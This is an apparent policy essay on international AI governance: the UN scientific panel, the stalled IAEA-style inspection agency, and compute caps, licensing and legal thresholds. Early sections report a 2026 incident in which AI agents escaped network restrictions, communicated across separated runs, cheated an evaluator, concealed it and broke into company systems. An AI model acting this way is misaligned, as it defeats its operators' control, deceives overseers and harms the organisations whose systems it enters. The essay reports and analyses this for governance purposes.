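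The panel counted more than 40 types of instruments for governing AI and found little evidence of how well any of them worked. It described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that wait for proof of a danger may be too late to prevent it, while those that act earlier may act on poor evidence. The International AI Safety Report had used the same phrase in 2025.

Little of this was new to specialists, since the document synthesized published research. Its value lay more in the fact that the panel's members, including scientists from China, Russia, Iran, Israel and the United States, had signed a document that plainly warned about loss of control.

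### The warning of September 2026

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September 2026, as world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly. It concerned an incident at OpenAI between May and July, in which AI agents in cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions and communicated across runs that the company meant to keep separate. The agents also cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No human directed the individual steps, according to the brief.

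The panel relied on disclosures by the two companies, an investigation by the independent evaluator METR, and wider research. It defined loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. Bengio said that researchers had long identified three conditions for it: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He said in the press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) that all three had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

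The panel thought the immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. This means that although people stopped this incident, they might not be able to stop a more capable system. The press release says that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling."

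The panel members gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control. They described practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for governments but did not recommend any. The panel also warned against "apocalyptic" language about AI, according to an AFP story in Deccan Chronicle's *Facts Over Fear* (2026).

### Criticisms and replies

The easiest criticism of the panel is that it duplicates other work, since two international reports now assess the risks of advanced AI each year and the same person leads both. In July the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) called its work "the first global, independent scientific assessment" of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. Three editions of the International AI Safety Report had already appeared, so this claim is hard to defend unless it rests mainly on the panel's coverage of opportunities. The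 panel responds that other assessments are limited in geography or subject, or lack continuity, while it has a standing mandate from the UN.

Most of the seven subjects in the UN panel's July report do not duplicate the Bletchley series, which gives little or no space to education, farming, languages and children's rights. The two overlap on dangerous capabilities and loss of control, and the UN panel cites the Bletchley report as a source. Governments should therefore not treat agreement between them on these points as two independent confirmations.

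The panel's broad scope limits the depth of its work. The July report covers seven subjects in 46 pages, excluding references, so a contested question often gets a sentence or two. The Manushya Foundation, a human rights group, dismissed it as a "citation collage" of 386 references. Yet the mandate requires the panel to cover opportunities as well as risks, and developing countries had pressed for a say in governing AI and a share of its benefits. A panel confined to frontier risks, as Suleyman and Schmidt wanted, would have offered them less and might have won fewer than 117 votes. The one large subject the panel omits is military AI, which the resolution excluded.

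Some of the same critics objected to the speed. The report was written in only three months by 40 people who had never worked together, while the IPCC took about two years over its first assessment. The panel therefore called the report preliminary and has promised a comprehensive one in 2027, in time for the second Global Dialogue in New York in May. The September brief is a better argument for working fast. It came out about two months after the incident ended, while leaders were still discussing it, and was marked as an unedited version that the panel would update. An assessment that needed line-by-line approval could not have appeared in time for those discussions.

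Some people who accept the panel's findings complained that it gave no policy advice. An article in Tech Policy Press credited the panel with confronting the concentration of computing power, data and talent, but faulted it for not proposing reforms to redistribute control over them. This is a criticism of the mandate, because governments asked for a non-prescriptive report, just as they do of the IPCC. The 2023 designs by Suleyman and Schmidt also ruled out policy proposals. The members still came fairly close to giving advice. They wrote that "legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems", and called a UN platform for talks between developers, states and scientists "one promising option".

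A related dispute concerns what counts as neutral. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the September brief treats a failure of corporate oversight as an unexplained technical problem inside the model. In their view, OpenAI's agents had a fixed goal, few legitimate options and weak rules, so harmful shortcuts were predictable. They think the brief should have put the company's legal liability first. They also object to reading agents' written reasoning as evidence of motives, although the panel had explained that it used words like "goal" and "cheat" as shorthand for observable behaviour.

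Tucker and colleagues have a point about emphasis. The brief discusses liability, but mostly as a source of difficult questions, and a government that wants to act now would get further with negligence law than with unsolved alignment problems. Both explanations can be true, however, and the panel gave both, at unequal length. A company may be at fault for securing a system poorly, and the system may still behave in ways that better security will not contain for long.

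Questions about independence could do more lasting damage. In a July critique, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) found that the panel had not resolved how it understands, secures and demonstrates its independence. In September, Ahmed (2026) alleged in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it assessed, and reported that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest.

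The rules offer partial protection. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. Donations must be public, and the July report lists the donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private foundation. But the resolution doesn't require the UN to publish members' disclosures, so outsiders have to take a good deal on trust. Publishing the disclosures would be a simple remedy.

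### Scoring the two tracks

Both bodies do what the advocates of an IPCC for AI wanted, which was to assess research for governments at regular intervals.

| Question | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Performs the function | Yes | Yes |
| Binding | No, but not part of the proposal | No, but not part of the proposal |
| Frontier states take part | Partly: China nominates an adviser, the United States no longer does | Partly: two members from each country, but the US government voted against |
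| Staff and money | Yes, mainly from Britain | Partly: existing UN resources and voluntary donations |
| Documented link | Yes to the IPCC idea, through Sunak's speech; no to a particular 2023 design | Yes to the Advisory Body's recommendation; no to a particular 2023 design |
| **Outcome** | **Adopted in part** | **Adopted in part** |

The International AI Safety Report would have scored higher in January 2025, as "adopted under another name". By then the United States and China had both nominated advisers, the secretariat was working, and the first full edition was out. The score is lower because the United States later withdrew, although the report continued much as before.

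Whether the UN panel counts as "adopted" depends on what it means for a state to take part. Two American scientists help write the reports, so someone who thinks a scientific body needs scientists, not governments, could reasonably say it does. The stricter reading, which requires governments to take part, seems better to me in only one respect, but an important one. The panel is meant to give governments a common account of the facts, and the US government, which hosts most of the leading developers, has rejected it.

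The resolution gave the panel no budget of its own. The members' terms run until February 2029, but the General Assembly may reconsider the panel's mandate before then, when it reviews the Global Digital Compact in the session that opens in September 2027.

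## Why the inspection agency was endorsed and then set aside

In 2023 the inspection agency had more famous supporters than the scientific panel. The founders of OpenAI, the UN Secretary-General and the British prime minister all spoke in favour of an "IAEA for AI", or something like it. By December 2026 no such agency existed. One reason is that its supporters had never agreed on what kind of agency they wanted.

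### What each backer asked for

OpenAI's founders had the clearest idea. They proposed an international authority that could inspect and test AI systems and set the level of security developers had to meet. They expected that tracking computing power and energy use "could go a long way" towards making this workable. They did not want the agency to stop anyone from building superintelligence. They wrote that doing so would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even that might fail.

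Guterres tied his endorsement to a study. Xinhua's *UN chief supports creation of AI watchdog body* (2023) reports that he first described his plan for an advisory body, which would "seriously prepare" various initiatives, and then said he would be favourable to an agency. A year later, *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations* (Lynch, 2024), an article for the development news site Devex, described the idea as a body to monitor and verify the use of AI for peaceful purposes. This is close to the IAEA's work on nuclear material but differs from testing whether a company's model is safe.

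Sunak wanted to make Britain the home of global AI safety regulation, an aim that covered where a watchdog might be based but not what powers it would have. By the end of October he was proposing an expert panel instead.

The Advanced AI Governance Organization that Ho and colleagues described in July 2023 would mainly write safety standards and help governments apply them, so that each national regulator did not have to start from nothing. It "may" also do monitoring, and the paper describes three levels of it. In the least intrusive, states or companies would report on themselves, as states do under the Paris Agreement. In the next, the organisation would check whether each country had adopted good rules and was enforcing them, roughly as the International Civil Aviation Organization does. Only the most intrusive version, in which inspectors would look for large data centres and enter them,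 resembles the IAEA. Ho and colleagues warned that the more intrusive the monitoring, the harder it would be to get states to agree.

| Backer | Whom the body would check | Strongest power | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's founders | Any project above a threshold | Inspecting systems and restricting their deployment | Members, funding and penalties |
| Guterres | Not specified | "Some" regulatory functions | Almost everything, which he left to member states |
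| Sunak | Not specified | Not specified | Almost everything except the location |
| Ho and colleagues | Mainly national regulators | Setting standards, and perhaps inspecting data centres | Whether to monitor at all |

A diplomat drafting a treaty in the autumn of 2023 would have had to choose which kind of agency to create, because each needs different access. An agency that checks companies needs access to trade secrets, one that checks regulators needs access to ministries, and one that verifies that AI is used peacefully needs access to armed forces.

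### How the IAEA checks a state

Nuclear safeguards work a good deal like an audit of a warehouse, and they have four steps.

1. The state declares what it has. It keeps accounts of the nuclear material at each site, including what arrives and what leaves, and sends them to the agency along with information about how the site is built.
2. Inspectors compare the accounts with the material. They count and weigh items, take samples for laboratory analysis, and check the seals and cameras they left on earlier visits.
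3. The agency follows up any discrepancy. A small one may be a measurement error, so it asks the state to explain. For plutonium, the amount that inspectors worry about is eight kilograms, roughly what someone would need for a bomb. If the explanation is not good enough, the matter goes to the Board of Governors, which decides whether the state has broken its agreement.
4. The Board can report the state to the UN Security Council, which alone can impose sanctions.

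The advisory body's final report, which the United Nations published in September 2024, counts 182 states that have signed comprehensive agreements of this kind. *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023), a commentary for the think tank Chatham House, explains that the inspections are meant to ensure that states without nuclear weapons do not move civilian material into military programmes. The five powers that already had the bomb when the Non-Proliferation Treaty was drawn up accepted no comparable duty.

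Iran's nuclear programme tested the inspection system. In *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, an article on the legal site Lawfare, Wasil (2024) recounts how Iran secretly began the programme in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Iranian whistleblowers exposed it, inspectors then found violations, and the agency reported Iran to the Security Council. After sanctions and negotiations, Iran accepted extensive inspections under a deal that took effect in 2016. The United States withdrew from the deal two years later. The first step had failed because Iran left the secret work out of its declarations, but inspectors could establish what had happened once they had a tip.

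### What an AI inspector could check

For AI, a declaration could cover advanced chips, the data centres that house them, and training runs (the long computations that produce a model). Chips and data centres are physical objects, so an inspector could count them much as the IAEA counts fuel rods. Training runs are harder to check because they are events that leave mostly digital records.

Counting chips is still useful, because it limits how large a model a site could have trained:

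training compute = number of chips × operations per second × share of time in use × seconds

Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and in use 40% of the time. Together they perform 4 × 10^19 a second and complete 10^26 operations in about 29 days. With 1,000 such chips, the same run would take almost eight years. An inspector who found only 1,000 chips could therefore rule out a recent run of that size at that site without seeing any of the company's code.

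The chip count limits how much computing a developer could have done but shows little about what the chips were used for. The same 100,000 chips might have trained one very large model, trained a hundred smaller ones, or spent the month answering customers' questions. An inspector would need records of which chips worked together, for how long and on what, and a way to confirm that the developer had not falsified them. A chip that has just trained a prohibited model looks like any other, whereas measuring uranium's enrichment shows whether it is suitable for a bomb. Weapons need uranium enriched to above 90%, according to Afina and Lewis.

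| Step in nuclear safeguards | Nearest equivalent for AI | What has no equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| The state declares material and sites | A state or company declares chips, data centres and training runs | A settled definition of what is dangerous enough to declare |
| Inspectors count and take samples | Inspectors count chips, read electricity meters and examine records of training runs | A physical trace showing what a chip computed |
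| The agency investigates shortfalls | The agency compares declared runs with what the chips could have done | A shortfall when someone copies a finished model |
| The Board reports to the Security Council | A new board reports to the same Council | A way to impose sanctions on a state with a veto |

Copying is the most serious of these gaps. Nuclear accounting works because stealing plutonium leaves less of it behind. A finished model is a set of files, so a thief could copy it and run the copy in another country while every chip stayed where the inspectors had counted it.

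The eight-kilogram figure for plutonium also has no lasting counterpart in AI. Engineers keep finding cheaper ways to train a model of a given ability, and Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the cost was falling about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that only a huge data centre could have produced would cost a hundredth as much to train four years later. An agency would have to keep lowering any compute threshold, and each reduction would give it more sites to inspect.

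Secrecy is a problem in both fields but probably a greater one in AI, where an inspector who understood a training run well enough to verify it might also learn how to repeat it. Ho and colleagues suggested that automated monitoring, perhaps using AI, could examine large runs without exposing secrets, but they did not describe a working system. They expected inspection to depend on negotiated access, because states could not observe enough from outside, and noted that negotiations over verification often fail.

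An agency using the methods of 2023 could have verified some things, mainly the number of chips at declared sites and the largest training run those chips could have completed. That would have been enough to support an agreement between states that already trusted each other somewhat. It would have reassured rivals much less, because each would worry about sites the other had not declared.

### How the proposal stalled at the UN

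Guterres asked his Advisory Body to consider the functions, form and timing of a new international agency. By the spring of 2024 the body had put the idea aside. In a presentation to member states on 25 March, which Lynch describes, it conceded that an agency modelled on the IAEA would be premature. It proposed instead a scientific panel, an annual high-level meeting on AI governance, a forum for technical standards, a partnership to help developing countries, a $10 billion fund and a small UN office.

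The Biden administration was even less receptive. In a confidential paper to other governments, which Devex reported on 25 April, it argued that "any proposals for new processes, panels, funds, partnerships, and/or mechanisms are premature". It doubted that a scientific panel could reach consensus, and thought that a UN policy forum might duplicate existing ones. It said existing UN agencies should do more instead. For example, the Food and Agriculture Organization could look at AI and food supplies, and the World Meteorological Organization at AI and weather forecasts.

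A month earlier the General Assembly had adopted a resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI that the United States had drafted and more than 120 countries had co-sponsored. The American paper rejected any reading of the resolution as a sign that Washington wanted a larger role for the UN, saying it should not be "misconstrued as identifying gaps" that called for new agencies. The administration accepted that the UN had a unique role in building consensus but did not want it at the centre of international work on AI.

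The Advisory Body had already given way on the agency when it made the proposals to which the American paper responded, so the order of events does not really support the conclusion that the United States blocked the agency. The body's members may have already known the American position, but the paper also objected to the scientific panel, which the General Assembly created anyway 16 months later. The panel had supporters who kept pressing for it, while nobody with a seat in the negotiations seems to have been pressing for inspectors in the spring of 2024.

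China also had its own reasons to be careful. A Chinese diplomat said at the opening of talks on the Global Digital Compact in April 2024 that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, and called for a process that respected national sovereignty and rested on consensus among states. Inspectors in Chinese data centres would have been hard to reconcile with those two conditions.

Money was also short. In the draft of the Compact that Devex saw, the Advisory Body's $10 billion fund had shrunk to a voluntary $100 million, less than a quarter of what the IAEA spends on its regular operations in a year. That money was meant to help poorer countries, a far more popular cause at the UN than inspection. When leaders adopted the Compact in September 2024, they promised a panel and an annual dialogue but made no provision for an agency.

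The Advisory Body explained its verdict in its final report, which the United Nations released in the same month. It wrote that the case for an agency with powers of "reporting, monitoring, verification and enforcement" had not been made "thus far", and that member states had shown little interest in an expensive new organisation. It did not say which reason mattered more. A better argument for the agency might overcome the first objection without persuading states to pay for it.

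The body left open the possibility of creating an agency later. It listed functions that the agency might have, including setting safety standards, investigating reports of incidents, verifying that states keep their obligations and coordinating emergency responses. It also named developments that could justify a formal process, including the prospect of AI systems that people could not control or contain, the deployment of systems that nobody could trace to a person, company or state, and signs of superintelligence. It saw no signs of superintelligence in the systems of 2024. In the meantime, it recommended keeping watch through the scientific panel, but acknowledged that governments might respond too late if they waited for a threat to appear.

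This sensibly kept the option open but left the preparation undone. The body noted that any decision to begin a formal process would lie with member states and suggested that the scientific panel could commission research on the question, but it did not propose that anyone draft an agency's statute in the meantime. In Kingdon's terms, it postponed the slow work of developing a solution until the next crisis, when there would be no time to do it.

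### The case against the analogy, and the replies

The nuclear comparison rests on several assumptions, and critics have attacked most of them.

When governments founded the IAEA in 1957, Hiroshima and Nagasaki had already proven the danger of nuclear weapons. Afina and Lewis wrote in June 2023 that there was "no hard scientific evidence" of a catastrophic risk from AI, and that fear of one was drawing attention away from harms already under way, especially to ethnic minorities and people in developing countries. Wasil acknowledged in late 2024 that experts still disagreed about whether, when and how the gravest threats would arise. This objection lost some of its force in September 2026, when the UN panel concluded that the conditions for losing control of an AI system had come together outside the laboratory. However, people contained that incident, and it was far less serious than the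 destruction of a city. Even after Hiroshima, governments took 12 years to set up the IAEA, which is discouraging for supporters of an AI agency.

Nuclear weapons also depend on scarce materials. Nobody can build one without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, so controlling the materials controls the weapons. Afina and Lewis argued that AI is "essentially software-based" and has no such bottleneck. Supporters of an agency reply that advanced chips are a bottleneck, at least during training. Wasil describes proposals for an agency that would monitor these chips and verify that their owners use them safely, just as the IAEA tracks uranium. Ho and colleagues point out that the supply chain for the chips runs through a few countries. In 2023, the United States, Japan and the Netherlands were already using export controls to keep some of the chips from China.

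The supporters have the better argument on this point, within limits. Afina and Lewis themselves accept that training can require supercomputers with "tremendous processing power". According to the UN panel's figures for 2025, 90% of the power of the largest known AI clusters was in the United States and China, so an inspectorate would have had a manageable number of sites to visit. But unlike uranium, chips have almost entirely legitimate uses, and a data centre may serve hospitals and banks on the same day it trains a dangerous model, so an inspector could not treat possession of chips as suspicious in itself.

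The objection about containment is harder to answer. Nuclear material leaves traces that inspectors can detect in tiny amounts, but software spreads without any, particularly when developers publish their models for anyone to download. In Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (October 2026), Vadim Kozyulin of the Diplomatic Academy of Russia's foreign ministry similarly considered an IAEA for AI unlikely because he thought verification was practically impossible. The most advanced work may be secret, the technology has an enormous number of users, and people can build it into all kinds of systems.

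Both OpenAI and Ho and colleagues had a partial answer, which was to supervise only frontier models. Kozyulin's point about the number of users matters less if the agency doesn't monitor users. But the frontier moves, and Ho and colleagues observed that models at the frontier a year earlier were already outdated and widely available. Control over training can therefore delay the spread of a capability but not prevent it. A delay may still be useful. Wasil thinks an agreement should aim to gain time for research on how to control advanced systems, and that no agreement could last forever.

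Even a perfect inspection system would leave the problem of enforcement. The IAEA "does not punish", as Wasil puts it, and depends on the Security Council and individual states to act on what it finds. He cites the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which has a similar structure. In 2021 it suspended some of Syria's rights for breaking the chemical weapons treaty, but Russia supported Syria, and the Security Council took no stronger measures. The two states with most of the frontier AI developers are both permanent members of the Council, so either could veto sanctions against itself.

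The main difference between the nuclear and AI cases seems to be who would be inspected. The nuclear powers built a system that mostly inspects other countries. A useful AI agency would start with the most powerful states and ask them to accept a degree of inspection that the nuclear powers never accepted.

Wasil thinks inspections are still valuable when punishment is uncertain, because governments can negotiate from an account of the facts they trust. Ho and colleagues looked for penalties that would not need the Security Council. States already keep out aircraft from countries that do not meet international safety standards, and they could refuse AI products on the same grounds. That might work on a country that wants to export AI to larger markets, but it is less likely to work on the United States or China, where developers have a huge market at home.

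Finally, the IAEA was part of a bargain in which states that gave up nuclear weapons were promised help with nuclear power, medicine and agriculture. The Advisory Body doubted that this would carry over to AI, since the nuclear bargain concerned weapons that are "expensive to build and difficult to hide", and AI weapons may be neither. Ho and colleagues proposed offering access to advanced AI or computing power in return for membership. This could attract countries that lack them, but the states an agency would most need to inspect already have both.

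Neither critique rejects international institutions as such. Afina and Lewis favoured a body inspired by the IPCC, along with national rules like those for new medicines, with staged public release and mandatory audits. Wasil wanted governments to learn from the IAEA's limits before copying it. Governments later took up the IPCC-style panel, which in June 2023 was arguably the less ambitious suggestion in a debate about watchdogs.

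### Later statements by Guterres and the head of the IAEA

Guterres shifted his support to bodies that he could get established. When the Advisory Body delivered its final report, he said he "fully" supported its recommendations, according to the United Nations. None of the seven was to create an agency. He later presented the Global Dialogue and the scientific panel as pillars of an "effective global AI system" in a speech published by the United Nations.

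His language became more urgent in 2026. At a press conference on 16 September, he named runaway AI as one of three existential threats and devoted nearly half of his opening remarks to AI. He warned that voluntary pauses would not work if only a few countries took part. Global Issues' *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres's agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026) reports that he called for guardrails and pointed to the scientific panel, but it does not mention an agency. Six days later, he urged leaders to regulate AI in his last address to the General Assembly, Slodkowski reported for Reuters in *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars* (2026).

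In November Guterres went further and asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports that he considered international oversight necessary to keep humanity in control. That oversight could mean an agency or something much weaker. After three years the proposal was about as vague as it had been in June 2023, and Guterres was at the end of his time in office.

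Rafael Grossi, the director general of the IAEA, which was the model for the proposed inspection agency, was openly sceptical. In July 2026 he told the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti that he was no great supporter of what some people call AI governance (*Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом*, 2026). He said that algorithms were so complex that it was almost impossible to grasp what was going on in Russia, China and the United States, and asked how anyone could put all of this in one bag and pretend to govern it.

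*رقابة عالمية على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), in the Saudi newspaper Al Watan, gave the same account six days later. It appears to draw on the same interview, so it shows that the remarks circulated but does not independently confirm their wording.

RIA reported in its headline that Grossi opposed "global control", which is somewhat stronger than what he said. He wanted a practical approach based on common criteria, and he wanted to work with leading AI companies to secure certain minimum guarantees, as the IAEA works with the Russian nuclear company Rosatom. This is fairly close to the milder forms of monitoring that Ho and colleagues had described. He ruled out a single authority over the whole field, which OpenAI's founders had not asked for either.

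Grossi's opinion deserves weight because he runs the world's best-known inspectorate, though his expertise is in nuclear verification and he gave no technical argument about chips or training runs. He also had other interests at the time, since by September he was a candidate to succeed Guterres. La Nación's *Grossi expuso su visión de la ONU en una columna* (2026) reports that he wanted the UN to have fewer functions and clearer priorities. A large new agency would have fitted poorly with those aims.

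### Scoring the inspection agency

The proposals of OpenAI and Guterres count here as proposals for inspections. Sunak's watchdog was too vague to score separately.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Performs the function | No: no international body inspects frontier developers |
| Binding | No, although the proposal makes little sense without legal force |
| Frontier states take part | No: there is no agency for them to join |
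| Staff and money | No |
| Documented link | The Advisory Body considered an agency at Guterres's request, but no institution resulted |
| **Outcome** | **Replaced by something weaker** |

Governments have done some work on the problem, which tips the balance against a verdict of "not adopted", though that verdict would also be reasonable. National institutes test some frontier models with the developers' consent, and their network is working out common methods. These arrangements address part of what worried OpenAI's founders, but a company can refuse to take part, and nobody checks on behalf of other countries whether it is keeping an agreed rule.

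The organisation that Ho and colleagues described has fared slightly better, since the network's guidance on testing is a small step towards international standards. The result is the same for compliance monitoring, which they had treated as optional.

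## What became of compute caps and international licensing

In 2023 several proposals called for an inspection agency to enforce rules based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. More compute had generally produced more capable models, and a developer can calculate the figure before training begins. By December 2026 governments had not agreed on a worldwide compute limit, and no international body issued licences. The European Union and several American states had written compute thresholds into law, but only to determine which developers have to test, report and publish.

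### Pauses, caps, licences and thresholds

People often ran four different measures together.

| Measure | What happens above the line | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Every developer stops | On a set date, or when a condition is met |
| Compute cap | Nobody may train the model | Only if the parties raise or lift the cap |
| Licence | A developer needs permission to train or release the model | Separately for each licence |
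| Compute threshold | A developer may go ahead but has to report, test or publish | When the law changes |

The same number can be used for any of the four. In 2023, one proposal used 10^24 operations as a cap, and another used it as the level at which licensing would start.

The pause letter of March 2023 set its limit at GPT-4 without giving a compute figure. OpenAI had not disclosed how much compute GPT-4 took (outside estimates put it at about 2 × 10^25 operations), so a rival could not have known exactly when it was about to exceed the limit. That uncertainty might have been tolerable for six months, but not in a permanent rule. No major laboratory announced a halt, and no government imposed one.

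### A cap in treaty form

The Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, a 2023 draft, combined a limit on training compute with a joint safety laboratory. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) wrote a full legal text, taking some principles from that draft and others from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

Under Miotti's treaty, states would prohibit anyone, including their own armed forces, from developing, possessing or using an AI system above 10^24 operations. Between 10^21 and 10^24, developers would have to show that they were following safety rules, for example on information security and outside audits. States would also ban human-level AI and superintelligence regardless of compute. They would declare the locations of their large concentrations of chips and negotiate the creation of an agency to enforce these rules.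 The agency could lift the compute cap if it found compelling evidence that it could build such systems safely. Some other designs would have exempted a single international laboratory from the cap, but Miotti's has no such exemption.

The cap was very strict for its time. It was only three times the compute used to train GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020 and which took about 3 × 10^23 operations, and roughly a twentieth of the estimate for GPT-4. Because the treaty covers possession and use as well as training, GPT-4 would have become illegal in every member state the day the treaty took effect. Member governments would have had to ban a product that many of their citizens and companies already used.

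The definitions also have a technical flaw, since they count only 32-bit operations. Developers mostly train with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so a literal reading could leave out much of a modern training run. California's later law avoids the problem by counting all "integer or floating-point operations".

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Unlike a cap, which forbids large models, a licence allows them under certain conditions. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) described how licensing could work across borders. They left out military AI because they expected agreement on it to take longer.

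1. Countries with advanced AI industries set up national regulators and help other countries do the same.
2. A group of like-minded states founds an International AI Organization, which writes minimum standards together with companies and the national regulators.
3. Each state passes laws that meet the standards. In the paper's example, it issues licences for models above 10^24 operations, for the companies that train them, and for data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips. A licensed data centre may not rent computing power to an unlicensed company.
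4. The organisation audits the country. It checks that the laws match the standards and that the regulator is able to enforce them.
5. If the country passes, the organisation certifies it.
6. Participating states refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries. They can also stop selling advanced chips to those countries.

The organisation could make the trade restrictions in the last step a condition of certification. Punishing a state that breaks an agreement usually takes political effort, which each government would rather leave to the others. Under this rule, every certified state would already have the punishment in its domestic law and would have to make an effort not to impose it.

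Trager and colleagues based most of this scheme on aviation, shipping and the international rules against money laundering. China, for example, accepts foreign pilots' licences only if they meet international aviation standards. The scheme would protect commercial secrets better than an IAEA-style agency, because international inspectors would not need to enter the leading laboratories. A country too small to run its own regulator could ask the organisation to monitor its companies.

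Customs officers would have found the import ban hard to enforce. They can identify an aircraft's country of origin, but can't easily tell which model helped to write a piece of software or design a machine part. Trager and colleagues accepted that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export controls would need to develop further. They also warned that the stricter version of the scheme could collapse if a few large markets left.

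The scheme never got far enough to test any of this. Trager and colleagues presumed that the leading AI countries were starting to regulate, and thought national licensing and liability systems were likely within a few years. They wanted states to agree on the organisation's structure within six months of a global summit. The Bletchley summit took place in November 2023, but its declaration did not mention certification. Sam Altman had asked a US Senate committee in May 2023 for an agency to license the most powerful models, but Congress did not create one. Without licensing in the country with the most frontier developers, an international organisation had little to certify.

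### The numbers that entered the law

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the federal government about training runs above 10^26 operations and to share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has a lower threshold of 10^25, above which a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

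California used the 10^26 threshold again in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53). Developers above the threshold must publish information about each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish their plan for managing catastrophic risks.

None of these laws sets a maximum on training compute. A company may use a thousand times the threshold amount to train a model if it carries out the duties the law imposes.

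New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by the American think tank AEI. Numerical thresholds remain unusual elsewhere. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found 17 jurisdictions that define which general-purpose models they regulate, but only the EU and South Korea add a numerical threshold to their definition. The other fifteen rely on a written description or on the type of content a model produces. A company that sells in all of these jurisdictions cannot use one calculation to find out which rules apply. Trager and colleagues had wanted to prevent this sort of inconsistency.

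*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that how California applies SB 53 will affect AI governance in the rest of the United States and abroad. That may well be true, but such influence is a much looser form of international coordination than certification.

### A worked example

For most language models, a simple formula gives a fair estimate of training compute:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

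Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

Meta published both figures for Llama 3.1 405B, a model it released in 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

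6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

Each set of rules would treat a new model of this size differently.

| Rule | Line | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti's draft treaty | Cap at 10^24 | Nobody may train, possess or use it |
| Example standard of Trager and colleagues | Licence from 10^24 | The developer needs a licence from its national regulator |
| EU AI Act | Threshold at 10^25 | The developer must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce risks, report incidents and secure the model |
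| US executive order (revoked) | Threshold at 10^26 | No report on the training run |
| California's SB 53 | Threshold at 10^26 | None of the duties for frontier models |

Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 with the same number of parameters. The formula covers only the main stage of training, but California also counts later stages, such as reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards. The formula therefore underestimates the total, and the gap grows as developers put more computing into those later stages.

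### Why a fixed number ages

Cheaper training also weakens limits written into laws and treaties. If algorithms become *g* times as efficient every year, then after *t* years:

compute needed = original compute ÷ g^t

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency was improving about sixfold a year, well above the rate Ho and colleagues cited in 2023. The table applies both rates to an ability that needs 10^26 operations when a law is passed.

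| Years later | Tenfold every two years | Sixfold every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.2 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

These rates are averages, and a particular dangerous ability may not follow them. But even at the slower rate, a developer after a year could reproduce the ability that a 10^26 threshold was meant to catch with a third of the computing, so the threshold would miss it.

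An unchanged cap loosens in the same way. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a developer who stayed within Miotti's cap of 10^24 operations for three years would end up with abilities that would have taken about 2 × 10^26 operations at the start, ten times the estimated amount used to train GPT-4. Progress would probably be slower under a real cap, because researchers discover many improvements by running large experiments.

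In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. This was the clearest sign yet that the compute thresholds in the law were out of date. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms. He also said that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents outside the scope of regulation.

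California had already run into this problem. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not apply to the incident and that state senator Scott Wiener called this a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

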